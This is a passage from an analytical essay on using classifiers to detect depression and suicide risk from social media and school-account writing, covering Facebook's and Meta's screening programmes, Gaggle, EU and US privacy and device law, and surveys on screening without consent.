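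The classifier assesses individual posts rather than people, and a reviewer reads every post it flags. The reviewer can have Facebook show the writer a helpline number and a prompt to contact a friend, or can ask local authorities to check that the person is safe (a wellness check). Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, counted over 100 wellness checks in one month, and Card counted over 1,000 by September 2018. In 2025, the company (now Meta) made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The 2025 total may include posts that users reported, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

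None of these announcements gives the number of visits that found somebody in danger or describes what happened to people afterwards. They therefore can't show how many lives the system saves or how often police visit someone who was joking.

### Why Europeans got a different version

Facebook left the European Union out of its screening from the start. Fortune (2017) reports that Rosen cited "sensitivities" he declined to discuss. VICE News attributed the decision to privacy law, which Facebook would not confirm. Becker's Hospital Review, an American trade publication, later named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as the reason. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, six months after Facebook announced the exclusion, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the company could see the new rules coming, and the EU's earlier data protection law also restricted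 the use of health data.

The best account of what happened next is in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021). The commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, supervises Facebook for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In early 2019 Facebook told the commission that it wanted to monitor European users' posts and interactions to identify people at risk of suicide, and pass their details to police and voluntary organisations. The commission questioned whether Facebook had a legal basis for this and adequate safeguards for sensitive data. Facebook argued that the GDPR's public interest exemption applied. The commission suggested that it consult public health authorities first, and Facebook agreed. Helen Dixon, then the data protection commissioner, called the plan a "project that needed further thinking and analysis" in The Journal's *'Needed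 further thinking'* (2021).

In late 2020 Facebook proposed to use the tool only to remove content that broke its rules, and the commission raised no significant concerns. Mosseri (2020) explains in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that software could now make a European's post about suicide harder to find, or delete it if the classifier was very confident, but could not send it to a human reviewer who might offer help. In the United States, automatic detection had flagged more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. The distinction between deleting a post and sending it for review makes legal sense because deletion does not require the company to decide anything about the author's health.

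This arrangement ended in the UK in April 2022 when, after talks with the health department and the UK privacy regulator, the company began sending British posts to its reviewers, who could contact the emergency services. The EU was still excluded then. Meta now claims on its *Suicide prevention* page that the technology gets help to people "in many countries", without listing them.

### What large platforms added in 2025 and 2026

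Meta's newest alerts are based on teenagers' searches. Since early 2026, Instagram has notified parents who use its supervision tools if their child searches for suicide or self-harm terms several times within a short period. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) says the company deliberately set a low threshold and expects some unnecessary alerts. Meta told parents and teenagers about the feature before it began, whereas Samaritans had not told the people Radar monitored. The alerts reached the EU in May and supervising parents worldwide in August. *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026) reports that they also covered Facebook searches by late October.

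In July Meta began sending parents similar alerts about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot. A separate AI system picks out the conversations, and a person checks each one before Meta alerts the parent. Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's intention is unclear.

Meta, Snap and TikTok also share signals about harmful content through a programme called Thrive, according to Meta's *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online* (2024). They do not share information about the users who posted it, so Thrive does not create a common list of people at risk.

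Meta's approach to depression and anxiety is far simpler. Instagram offers links to support when someone searches for broader mental health topics, which doesn't require assessing the person from their posts.

### The document about insecure teenagers

On 1 May 2017 The Australian reported on a confidential 23-page Facebook document. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*, the newspaper said Facebook could monitor posts and pictures in real time to work out when young people needed "a confidence boost". ITPro's *Facebook denies targeting adverts at young teenagers* reports that the moods included "stressed", "defeated", "overwhelmed", "anxious" and "useless", and that the users were as young as 14.

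In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article's premise misleading and denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It also admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

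The two accounts agree that Facebook analysed young users' emotions and shared the results with an advertiser, but they disagree about whether advertisers could act on the results. Aggregating the results does not settle the privacy question, because software must first analyse individual posts. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA, Public Interest Groups Call on Facebook to Release Information* (2017) records that several groups asked Facebook to publish the whole document, which would have helped resolve the dispute.

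The allegation came up again in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers know when teenagers felt worthless or helpless. Meta said her testimony was false. Neither side has identified an ad campaign that demonstrably used a teenager's mood.

### Pupils' writing on school accounts

American schools provide the best evidence of what happens when people act on flags every day. The software monitors school accounts and devices, which pupils also use for private writing, but not social platforms. Nearly half of American schoolchildren may be monitored this way, according to an estimate that the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites in explaining its lawsuit for a district's records.

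*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes Gaggle's system, which covers about six million pupils in 1,500 school districts. An algorithm scans what pupils search for and write, at any hour, and sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to Gaggle's reviewers. The reviewers alert the school if they consider it potentially serious. In an emergency they phone school officials, and they may call the police if nobody answers.

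In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle generated alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, around 10% of enrolment, and about one in four pupils at one arts school. More than 1,000 documents triggered alerts for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Some of the documents were serious, but others were short stories, essays or jokes.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) gives a rough measure of the precision of Gaggle's alerts. In ten months Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and officials judged almost two thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of these came from homework. Gaggle's own staff had already filtered the alerts, so many false alarms got past human review. One pupil triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

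In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl for a racist joke about killing people that she made in a school chat, and she spent a night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

Privacy failures have harmed pupils who were never in danger. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters nearly 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, because the links to Gaggle's screenshots were not password-protected. At least six of these pupils may have been outed to school staff as gay or transgender. Schools in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family.

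Counsellors value some alerts. One in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling. A pupil near Seattle who was possibly being trafficked used the system to reach staff, knowing they would read the messages. But a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found "scant evidence" of benefit or harm, and Vancouver's three-year contract cost about as much as one extra counsellor.

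US courts are now considering the limits. Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging that the scanning violated their privacy and press freedom. The district meanwhile replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. In 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees for mishandling their requests for records, and the main case is due for a jury trial in January 2027, according to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*. In *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a school had punished a pupil over an email draft written off campus. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, treats the case as a sign of how far school surveillance now reaches.

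### Advertising, hiring and insurance

In 2022, Brunel University London announced a program that detects depression from tweets and named employment screening and police investigations as possible uses. *Cost-sensitive Boosting Pruning Trees for depression detection on Twitter* (2019) describes the method, which builds decision trees one after another, trims them, and gives more weight during training to the users it is most important to identify. The researchers tested it on two Twitter collections, both of which label users as depressed if they publicly stated a diagnosis. An employer who used such a program would be most likely to reject applicants who had been open about their illness.

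Companies have tried to judge customers and job applicants from their posts, though not to detect depression. In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer young drivers discounts based on personality traits inferred, with their permission, from their Facebook posts and likes. Facebook blocked the scheme just before its launch. In 2018 an American start-up, Predictim, was using babysitters' posts to produce risk scores, including one for a bad attitude, which it sold to parents. Facebook and Twitter restricted its access to their data. The platforms' own rules stopped or hampered both companies, but platforms can change their rules or sell such scores themselves.

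The known cases of advertisers using mental health data involve sources other than people's posts. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, gave Facebook the email addresses of millions of visitors and customers to show them advertisements and find similar people, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, also sell lists of people by health condition. When Joanne Kim of Duke University contacted 37 brokers for *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), 11 were willing to sell mental health data, including data on people with depression and anxiety.

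A broker could add flags from public posts to these lists at little cost. People fear this, and fear that insurers or employers will buy depression scores, but neither practice has been documented. An employer's purchase of a score would be hard to detect, since rejected applicants seldom learn which data the employer consulted.

### Health data in the EU and the UK

The GDPR applies in the EU, and the UK kept a nearly identical version after leaving. It defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. A flag for possible depression fits that definition well. Article 9 prohibits anyone from processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, so a platform that wanted to screen users would need to fit one of these:

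| Exception | Could it cover screening from posts? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes, if the user freely agrees to this specific use; accepting general terms of service is not enough |
| Vital interests | Only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so perhaps in an emergency |
| Data that the person has manifestly made public | Probably for a diagnosis stated in an open post; doubtful for an illness inferred from other posts |
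| Substantial public interest | Only if an EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards |
| Health care | If a health professional bound by secrecy is responsible, or someone else under a similar duty |

Facebook relied on the public interest rather than consent under the GDPR, so Becker's Hospital Review oversimplified when it described the GDPR as requiring consent. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 spells out more of what counts as public interest, including safeguarding children and adults at risk. This may help to explain why the UK allowed human review of suicidal posts before the EU did.

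Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it hard for a platform to argue that it only handles ordinary posts and that a guess about depression is not health data. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the court ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it ruled that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the customer might be buying them for someone else, so a probable link to a person's health is enough.

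In a 2023 dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU Court of Justice ruled that sensitive data keep their protection whether or not the information is correct. On that reasoning, a wrong prediction that someone is depressed is still health data. The court also read the exception for public data narrowly. Users make what they enter on a site manifestly public only if they have clearly chosen, for example through their settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the court held in 2024 that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

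These rulings suggest that someone who posts openly about cooking and football has not made their depression public, even if a classifier can detect it in those posts. But none of the cases involved a health score computed from a person's own posts, so the question remains unsettled.

The GDPR also limits how an insurer or employer could use a depression score. It restricts decisions with significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, and is stricter still when they involve health data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German credit agency that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company that sold depression scores could be responsible in the same way.

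Enforcement has mostly concerned advertising. In October 2024 the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million over its use of members' data for behavioural analysis and targeted advertisements, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*.

### Platform rules and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, including health data, even if the user consents. A platform therefore may not advertise sleeping pills to users it has flagged as anxious. A separate clause bars platforms from showing users they know are minors advertisements based on any profiling, so a tool like the one alleged in 2017 would now be illegal in the EU. Neither clause bans inferring a user's mental health from posts, and a message pointing flagged users to a public helpline would probably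 not count as advertising.

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover screening based only on what people write. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but it defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that analysing the content of written text falls outside this definition, while analysing how someone types falls inside it. A school could therefore scan essays for sadness without breaking this ban, but could not also analyse the rhythm of the pupil's typing.

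Other parts of the act depend on what a system is for. Software that filters job applicants or sets prices for life and health insurance counts as high-risk, whatever data it uses. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their data and allow human oversight. An amendment moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The high-risk list does not include platforms screening their own users to offer them support.

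### Gaps in US law

HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, covers health insurers, most health care providers, and companies that handle records for them. It protects a patient's description of their depression in a hospital file, but not the same words posted on Facebook or a flag that Facebook derives from them.

The FTC can act against companies outside HIPAA if their conduct is unfair or deceptive. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and accept a ban on sharing health data for advertising, after breaking its promise to keep customers' information private. The same year GoodRx, a discount service for prescription medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers without the users' knowledge. Both cases depended heavily on concealment or broken promises, so a platform that disclosed its screening in its terms would be harder to pursue,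 though the FTC could still argue that the practice was unfair.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs a consumer's consent to collect such information unless it is necessary for a service the consumer requested, and individuals can sue. The act is the closest American counterpart to Article 9 of the GDPR. A platform that secretly scored Washington residents for depression would very probably violate it.

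The act exempts information that people have lawfully made available to the general public, but it is unclear whether this exemption covers inferences drawn from public posts. In 2022, California's attorney general interpreted that state's general privacy law to treat an inference about a consumer as personal information even if a company drew it from public sources, but a Washington court might disagree.

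Nevada and Connecticut also regulate data that companies use to identify someone's health condition. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data altogether and allows companies to collect it only if it is strictly necessary for a product or service that the consumer requested. People in many other states have much less protection, so whether the same flag is legal may depend on where the user lives.

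The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring a medical examination before making a job offer. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a personality test with a depression scale was such an examination, although the company had not used it to diagnose anyone. Scoring an applicant's tweets for depression seems to serve a similar purpose, but the applicant takes no test, and the court did not consider that situation.

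### When a classifier becomes a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its developer intends it to do. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The EU's definition also covers predicting and monitoring disease. A program sold to identify people with an undiagnosed anxiety disorder would fit both definitions, but it would fit neither if it were sold to measure the mood of a brand's followers.

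The US exempts from medical device regulation software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and some software that supports clinicians, provided the clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also chooses not to enforce its device rules against certain low-risk products, such as symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A PHQ-9 questionnaire on a website may qualify. A neural network that analyzes posts without the user's request and doesn't explain its results is a harder case, especially if it tells users directly that they may be depressed.

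In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into medical device class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. A device that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, but the 2026 amendment postponed the resulting duties to 2 August 2028.

Since 2021, Meta has stated that its suicide-detection algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat any mental health or other condition". The wording closely matches the legal definition of a medical device, and the system does look for dangerous posts rather than illness. A platform that flagged users for depression could add the same disclaimer, but it would be less convincing because depression is a diagnosis. If the platform described its flags as signs of "low mood" and linked to general advice, it might avoid device regulation entirely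 while running the same classifier on the same people.

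## Is it acceptable to screen people who have not agreed?

The law leaves much about screening people without their consent open, especially in the United States. Whether a platform ought to flag people who never agreed is a separate question. Researchers have asked social media users versions of it, and the answers depend heavily on whether users would be asked for permission first.

### What users think

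In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 social media users in the UK, recruited partly through mental health charities. Sixty-two percent of respondents had at some point had depressive symptoms serious enough that they considered seeking help. The researchers asked respondents to suppose that software could reliably detect low mood from Facebook posts, so that people could be told about services.

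| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I support the idea of this software | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| I would consent to analysis of my own posts | 69 of 157 (44%) |
| I would be comfortable with analysis of my posts without my explicit consent | 24 of 157 (15%) |

Respondents also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that they would worry about their privacy (3.91) and that the analysis might out people as depressed (3.73). They tended to agree that it could find people who struggle to seek help (3.58), but not that the benefit to individuals outweighed the risk to their own privacy (2.80).

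Two of the ratings make safeguards harder to design. Respondents did not expect to feel comfortable even if they knew about the analysis (2.66). They also disliked the thought of a human analysing their posts (2.25) more than they disliked an algorithm doing it (2.68). Utsa calls for human oversight to catch wrong flags, but oversight usually means that a stranger reads the posts.

The sample was small and self-selected. The survey ran from February to October 2018, and people were probably warier after newspapers revealed in March that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. People who had been depressed were less willing to consent than the others (41% against 53%), though the difference could be due to chance.

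Many respondents also doubted that the method would work on them. Only 23% thought that a recent low mood would have been evident from their public activity. Of the 44 people who answered a question about posting when their mood was very low, 33 said they posted less than usual and five said they posted more. When respondents described their state of mind on Facebook, 75% did so to friends only and 12% publicly. These answers are self-reported, and studies that counted posts disagree about whether depressed people write less. But if the answers are accurate, a classifier that reads public posts would have less to analyze when a user's mood is very low, which is when detection matters most.

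*Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016) describes more relaxed opinions in focus groups with 26 Twitter users in the western United States, 16 of whom reported a diagnosis of depression. Most accepted using tweets to estimate how common depression is, provided the data were anonymous and combined across many people, though even then two participants called it "creepy".

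The groups were divided over singling out individuals. One woman with a history of depression said that being told by an algorithm that she seemed low might make her feel worse. Others thought that software could notice people whose friends ignore them, and one man admitted that he unfollowed anyone who posted that their life was terrible. The groups responded most warmly to a different proposal, in which a psychiatrist would track a patient's mood through posts between appointments, with the patient's explicit consent.

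Newer surveys find much more willingness, but they ask people to agree to something different. *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection* (Derksen, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 2,390 UK adults. Of the 797 asked about depression, 74% said they would definitely or probably share internet use data for research on detecting it early. People who had had depression were more willing (80%) than those who had not (72%). The respondents belonged to a paid survey panel, which may attract people who are less concerned about sharing data. The data types listed included searches, purchases and location but not social media posts.

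People may be sensitive about the use of their posts. *Exploring the Views of Young People* (Dekel, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in 2019 and early 2020, of 1,765 people in the UK aged 16 to 24, most of whom had a history of self-harm. Of the respondents, 39% reacted negatively to the use of their posts for research, and another 33% would agree only on certain conditions. Many considered their posts more personal than their medical records. However, *Patient listening on social media for patient-focused drug development* cites a study by Padrez and colleagues in which 71% of emergency department patients with a social media profile let researchers compare their posts with their medical records. Unlike the survey respondents, who were asked about a hypothetical case, those patients made a real decision.

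The high figures all measure how many people say yes when asked. Only Ford and colleagues asked about analysis without consent, so the 15% figure depends on one small survey.

### How research goes ahead without consent

Nearly every classifier in this field was trained on posts by people who did not know about it. Utsa's ethics statement, which is typical, classifies the work as "Not Human Subjects Research" under US federal rules because the posts were public and the user names had been replaced. Under those rules, a study involves human subjects if the researcher interacts with living people, or obtains, analyses or generates private information that can be traced to them. Public posts do not count as private information, and replacing the user names is supposed to make them untraceable.

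An ethics board can also exempt a study from full review or waive consent. Boğaziçi University in Istanbul granted both to Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues (2026) for *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, a study of 75,985 Reddit posts. The researchers acknowledge that the Reddit users never explicitly consented and may not expect their posts to inform mental health algorithms. They also paraphrased every example, because anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine and find its author. Removing user names therefore protects people less than the rules assume.

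Researchers sometimes waive consent themselves. For *Natural Language Processing for Depression Prediction on Sina Weibo*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), three annotators read posts by users of the Chinese platform and labelled 1,600 of the users as depressed. They relied mostly on stated diagnoses, but also on mentions of medication or suicidal thoughts. The researchers applied "the standards for waiving informed consent" on the grounds that the posts were public and that they had removed identifying details.

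There is a strong practical case for research that screens people without their agreement. Yates and colleagues' collection covers more than 116,000 people, many of whom have probably abandoned their accounts, and those who answered a request for consent would be an unrepresentative sample. Such research also takes no action on any individual, which is close to what Mikal's participants were prepared to accept.

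But the US definition includes the word "generates", which is a problem for classifiers. A post about insomnia is public, but a score that marks its writer as probably depressed is new information. If that score stays attached to an identifiable account, it looks much like private information that the researcher has generated. Utsa avoids the problem because the user names were removed before the analysis. A platform that wanted to message somebody could not remove the names, because it would need to know whom to contact.

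Chancellor and colleagues' 2019 taxonomy, as summarised by Ford and colleagues, sorts ethical tensions into three groups: the gap between ethics committees and social media research, the validity of the data and methods, and the consequences for the people affected. It makes sense to count validity as an ethical matter, because someone might reasonably give up some privacy for an accurate warning but not for one with the error rates that Kelley and colleagues found.

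Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) changed their minds about their own study after publishing it. They had trained a classifier on 6.5 million tweets to recognise people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic, and it reached an F1 of 0.81 for user profiles. In an *Addendum* that July, they called the lack of explicit consent the study's main limitation and said they had deleted the data and the models, which they had never shared. They warned that insurers, employers, universities or governments could misuse such a model. They asked other researchers to pause work on predicting autism from social media, find ways to obtain consent on a large scale, and survey autistic people about whether they want such tools.

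Deleting a model protects people only from that copy, because someone could rebuild it using the published method and tweets that are easy to find again by hashtag. The warning about misuse would also apply if every user had consented, because a model trained on volunteers can be run on anybody. Consent to training and consent to screening are therefore separate questions. There is a reasonable case for requiring consent to training, but it depends a lot on how safely researchers keep the data. Even Utsa, who did not get consent for training, wants explicit consent to screening, separate from a platform's terms of service.

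### Why a platform might not ask

The best argument for screening people without their consent is that those who most need help may be the least likely to opt in. Someone too depressed to ring a doctor is unlikely to look for a setting that turns on depression screening. Untreated illness is harmful, and societies impose some health measures on everyone. One of Mikal's participants compared monitoring tweets to putting fluoride in the water, which nobody chooses but which does more good than harm.

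The comparison works for counting cases in a population, which is what she was discussing, but not for screening. Adding fluoride to water does not single anyone out, and health authorities do it because trials and long experience suggest that it prevents tooth decay. Flagging people from their posts has no such record. If that is because nobody has yet run a trial, that is a reason to run one with volunteers.

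The argument that the posts are public anyway does not cover what people write to friends or closed groups, which a platform can also read. Most of Ford's respondents described their moods in those less public places, so a platform that screened only public posts would miss most of what it was looking for.

Seeing a link to a helpline does nobody much harm, but that does not make the analysis behind it less intrusive. The platform has to score all 100,000 newcomers to choose the few thousand who see the link. If it showed the link to everyone, the alternative raised earlier, it would not need to score anybody.

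Some of Ford's respondents argued, more cynically, that platforms already profile people to sell them things, so they might as well do it for a good cause. Respondents were a little less uncomfortable with analysis for charities' services (2.79) than for brands' advertising (2.44). Both ratings are below the neutral point, though, and people's tolerance of profiling for advertising is a poor reason to add profiling for a good cause.

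### What is wrong with not asking

A classifier that infers depression from someone's posts about sleeping badly, missing a party and being unable to face the washing-up produces health information that the person did not disclose and may not know. On the standard account of patient autonomy, a choice is autonomous if the person makes it intentionally, with understanding and free of controlling influence. That account suits a patient deciding about a treatment with a doctor. Depression detectors reach people before they have any contact with health care, so there is no such decision to protect. Laacke, Mueller and colleagues therefore proposed an extended concept of health-related digital autonomy in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2021.

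One of Ford's respondents pointed out that friends and family already do this analysis and act on it. But a friend keeps no record of the worry and can ask about it, whereas a platform can store, copy and sell its score, and users who don't know about the score cannot correct it. Many scores would need correcting. In the earlier example of 100,000 newcomers, the classifier that read 100 posts flagged 6,200 well people. It would be odd to call a false flag a disclosure of someone's health, but an insurer who bought the list would treat these people the same as those flagged correctly.

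The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has the best-known answer to the claim that anyone may use public information for any purpose. In her theory of contextual integrity, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a flow of information breaches privacy when it violates those norms. The norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. On this view, a GP may send a patient's details to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, and it matters little whether those details are secret or public.

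Mikal's participants reasoned in much the same way without the theory. One woman would give researchers free access to tweets, charge advertisers for the same tweets, and refuse the government access. Another thought she might object to analysis of Facebook posts but not tweets, because Facebook offers some privacy.

The theory's weak point is that it seems to favour whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum allows for this by arguing that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. One could argue that screening does this on a depression support forum, whose members come for help with depression and might welcome a moderator's message. That is much harder to argue for a forum about football or Pokémon, and a classifier that finds people before they mention any trouble would have to work mainly on forums like those.

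Accepting a platform's terms of service is not informed consent if users misunderstand what can be collected. A platform might say that its users agreed by accepting the terms, and many of Mikal's participants thought so too, saying that anyone who posts in public and leaves the privacy settings alone has consented to data collection. But some participants believed that old tweets were out of reach because Twitter's own pages would not scroll back that far, or that having few followers kept their tweets more or less hidden. Others called the terms "a wall of text that no one ever reads". Misunderstanding is still common. Of the people Derksen and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 44% wrongly thought that internet use data included the content of their emails.

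Screening could also drive people away from support they value. Of the 44 people who answered Ford's question about friends' support on social media, 31 valued it when they felt low. Some might stop posting if they knew that a classifier was analysing their posts. Users with mental health problems predicted this when Samaritans launched Radar, but nobody seems to have measured whether depression screening has this effect.

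Screening could harm more people than it helps even if it discouraged only a few from confiding online. Among 100,000 newcomers, the best eRisk system would flag about 4,700 of the 5,000 who are ill. If the message persuaded one in ten of them to start treatment, 470 people would benefit. If screening made one newcomer in 200 stop confiding in people online, 500 would lose that support. Treatment presumably helps a person more than kind replies do, so this doesn't prove net harm, but it shows that a platform could ignore the effect only if it were very small. Screening in secret would avoid the effect only until people found out.

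### What short histories change

When classifiers needed a year of tweets, a user could avoid them by opening a new account. People with something sensitive to ask often open an account under an invented name, use it for a question or two and abandon it. If three posts were enough, a classifier could screen these accounts too. It would flag a pseudonym, which reduces the harm, but the platform usually holds an email address or device identifier that links the pseudonym to a person.

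Posting little would also stop protecting users. Mikal's participants saw privacy as something users create for themselves by censoring what they write, deleting posts or leaving. These measures work against a system that needs hundreds of posts, but not against one that has scored the user by the third post, after about 80 words. Someone who deletes a post the next morning still has no way to delete the score.

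Screening people from their first posts would also require earlier notice. A platform that reads long histories can announce its plans and give users months to object. If it screens people after three posts, it can ask only at registration, when they are clicking through the other sign-up screens.

The evidence that three posts are enough to detect depression or anxiety is very poor. A platform can already score a new account, but the score will often be wrong. This may be worse for the user than an accurate score, because a newcomer with three posts has no longer history to point to when disputing a flag, as someone with 2,000 posts would.

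### Teenagers and emergencies

Young people's views don't support screening them without consent, even though they are the obvious candidates for an exception because many disorders begin early and few teenagers with depression get adequate treatment. In Ford's survey, respondents aged 16 to 24 were keener than most on the software. About 85% supported it and 70% would consent to it, but only 20% were comfortable with it being used without their consent. This age group had just 24 respondents. Dekel and colleagues questioned a much larger group, which was more sceptical of research on posts, and 77% strongly agreed that people should be able to opt out of sharing mental health data.

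A parent's permission may be enough to screen a child of eight, but it isn't enough for a 16-year-old, who may be writing about that parent. The alerts that school software sent about pupils' sexuality show the risk of notifying the wrong adult. Telling only the teenager avoids this, but a minor would then learn, perhaps wrongly and while alone, that they may be ill. A sensible compromise would let the teenager choose which adult is told about a flag, though the platform would still need the teenager's agreement beforehand.

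Emergencies can justify acting without consent because there may be no time to ask. Hardly anyone thinks a passer-by needs consent to pull somebody out of a river, and European law has an exception for vital interests. Depression and anxiety are rarely that urgent. Clinicians diagnose them only after weeks or months of symptoms, which leaves plenty of time to ask for consent.

Even for suicide, the argument from rescue justifies acting on a danger that someone has noticed, but it does not by itself justify reading everyone's posts to look for danger, since most of those people will never be in any. Researchers can do a good deal without reading everyone's posts. *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents* analysed over six million text entries from two groups of young people already known to be at elevated risk, one of 208 and one of 257.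 A word list made for adolescents' language found suicide-related entries better than language models that had seen only a few examples. Monitoring a few hundred people at high risk is easier to justify than monitoring a platform, and it produces fewer false alarms because the danger is more common among them.

### Asking first

The simplest alternative is to let users turn screening on themselves. The table shows the drawback, using the earlier example of 100,000 newcomers, 5,000 of them ill, and the best eRisk system. It assumes that people agree at the rates different surveys found for those with and without a history of depression, which is only a rough stand-in for being depressed now, except in the last row, which assumes much lower uptake.

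| Who is screened | Ill users flagged | Well users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without asking | 4,700 | 3,400 | 58% |
| 41% of ill and 53% of well users (Ford and colleagues) | 1,900 | 1,800 | 52% |
| 80% of ill and 72% of well users (Derksen and colleagues) | 3,700 | 2,500 | 60% |
| 5% of each | 235 | 170 | 58% |

The mix of volunteers greatly affects how many ill people the system reaches but has little effect on how many of its flags are correct. Real uptake would probably be nearer the bottom of the table, since agreeing in a survey takes less effort than finding the switch to turn screening on.

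Opt-in screening also weakens the case for reading posts, because the platform can simply show the PHQ-9 to anyone who has agreed. A classifier could most likely add a record of moods over time. Several of Mikal's participants said they could never tell a therapist how long they had felt a certain way, and liked the idea of a graph of their moods. That use needs a long history of posts and a patient already in treatment, which is almost the opposite of flagging strangers after three posts.

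For research, people can donate their posts together with a questionnaire score or their medical records, much as Ernala and colleagues recommend. Samples collected this way are smaller, however. *Adolescent Social Communication Through Smartphones* linked lower daily mood to more self-focused language in 22,152 messages from only 30 adolescents.

People who donate their data also differ from those who don't. In Derksen's survey, men were more willing than women to share data for detecting depression (80% against 70%). Dekel and colleagues found that among young people who had harmed themselves, 34% of those who had contacted health services were extremely likely to share mental health data for research, compared with 22% of those who had not. So people who have not yet asked for help, whom early detection is supposed to find, are the most likely to be missing from the data. Recruiting more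 volunteers would not fix this, so researchers would have to recruit untreated people deliberately, for example by giving questionnaires to a random sample and asking all of them for their posts.

Donated data can also include posts by people who donated nothing, as the whole threads in the 2025 eRisk data did. A phone app called EARS avoids this by recording only what the phone's owner types. *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood* describes its use with adolescents, who also answered a daily question about their mood in the app. The researchers collected what participants typed in every application, from text messages to web searches, encrypted it and kept it on a server that only the study team could open. This is far more intrusive than reading public posts, but it is more acceptable because participants know about the app and can delete it.

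More data from willing people has not yet produced very accurate predictions. Kadirvelu (2026) combined pupils' own reports with data from their phones and tested the models on a separate group of 45. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the outcome, where guessing gives 0.5. This measure is the average of the share of affected people a model flags and the share of unaffected people it does not flag.

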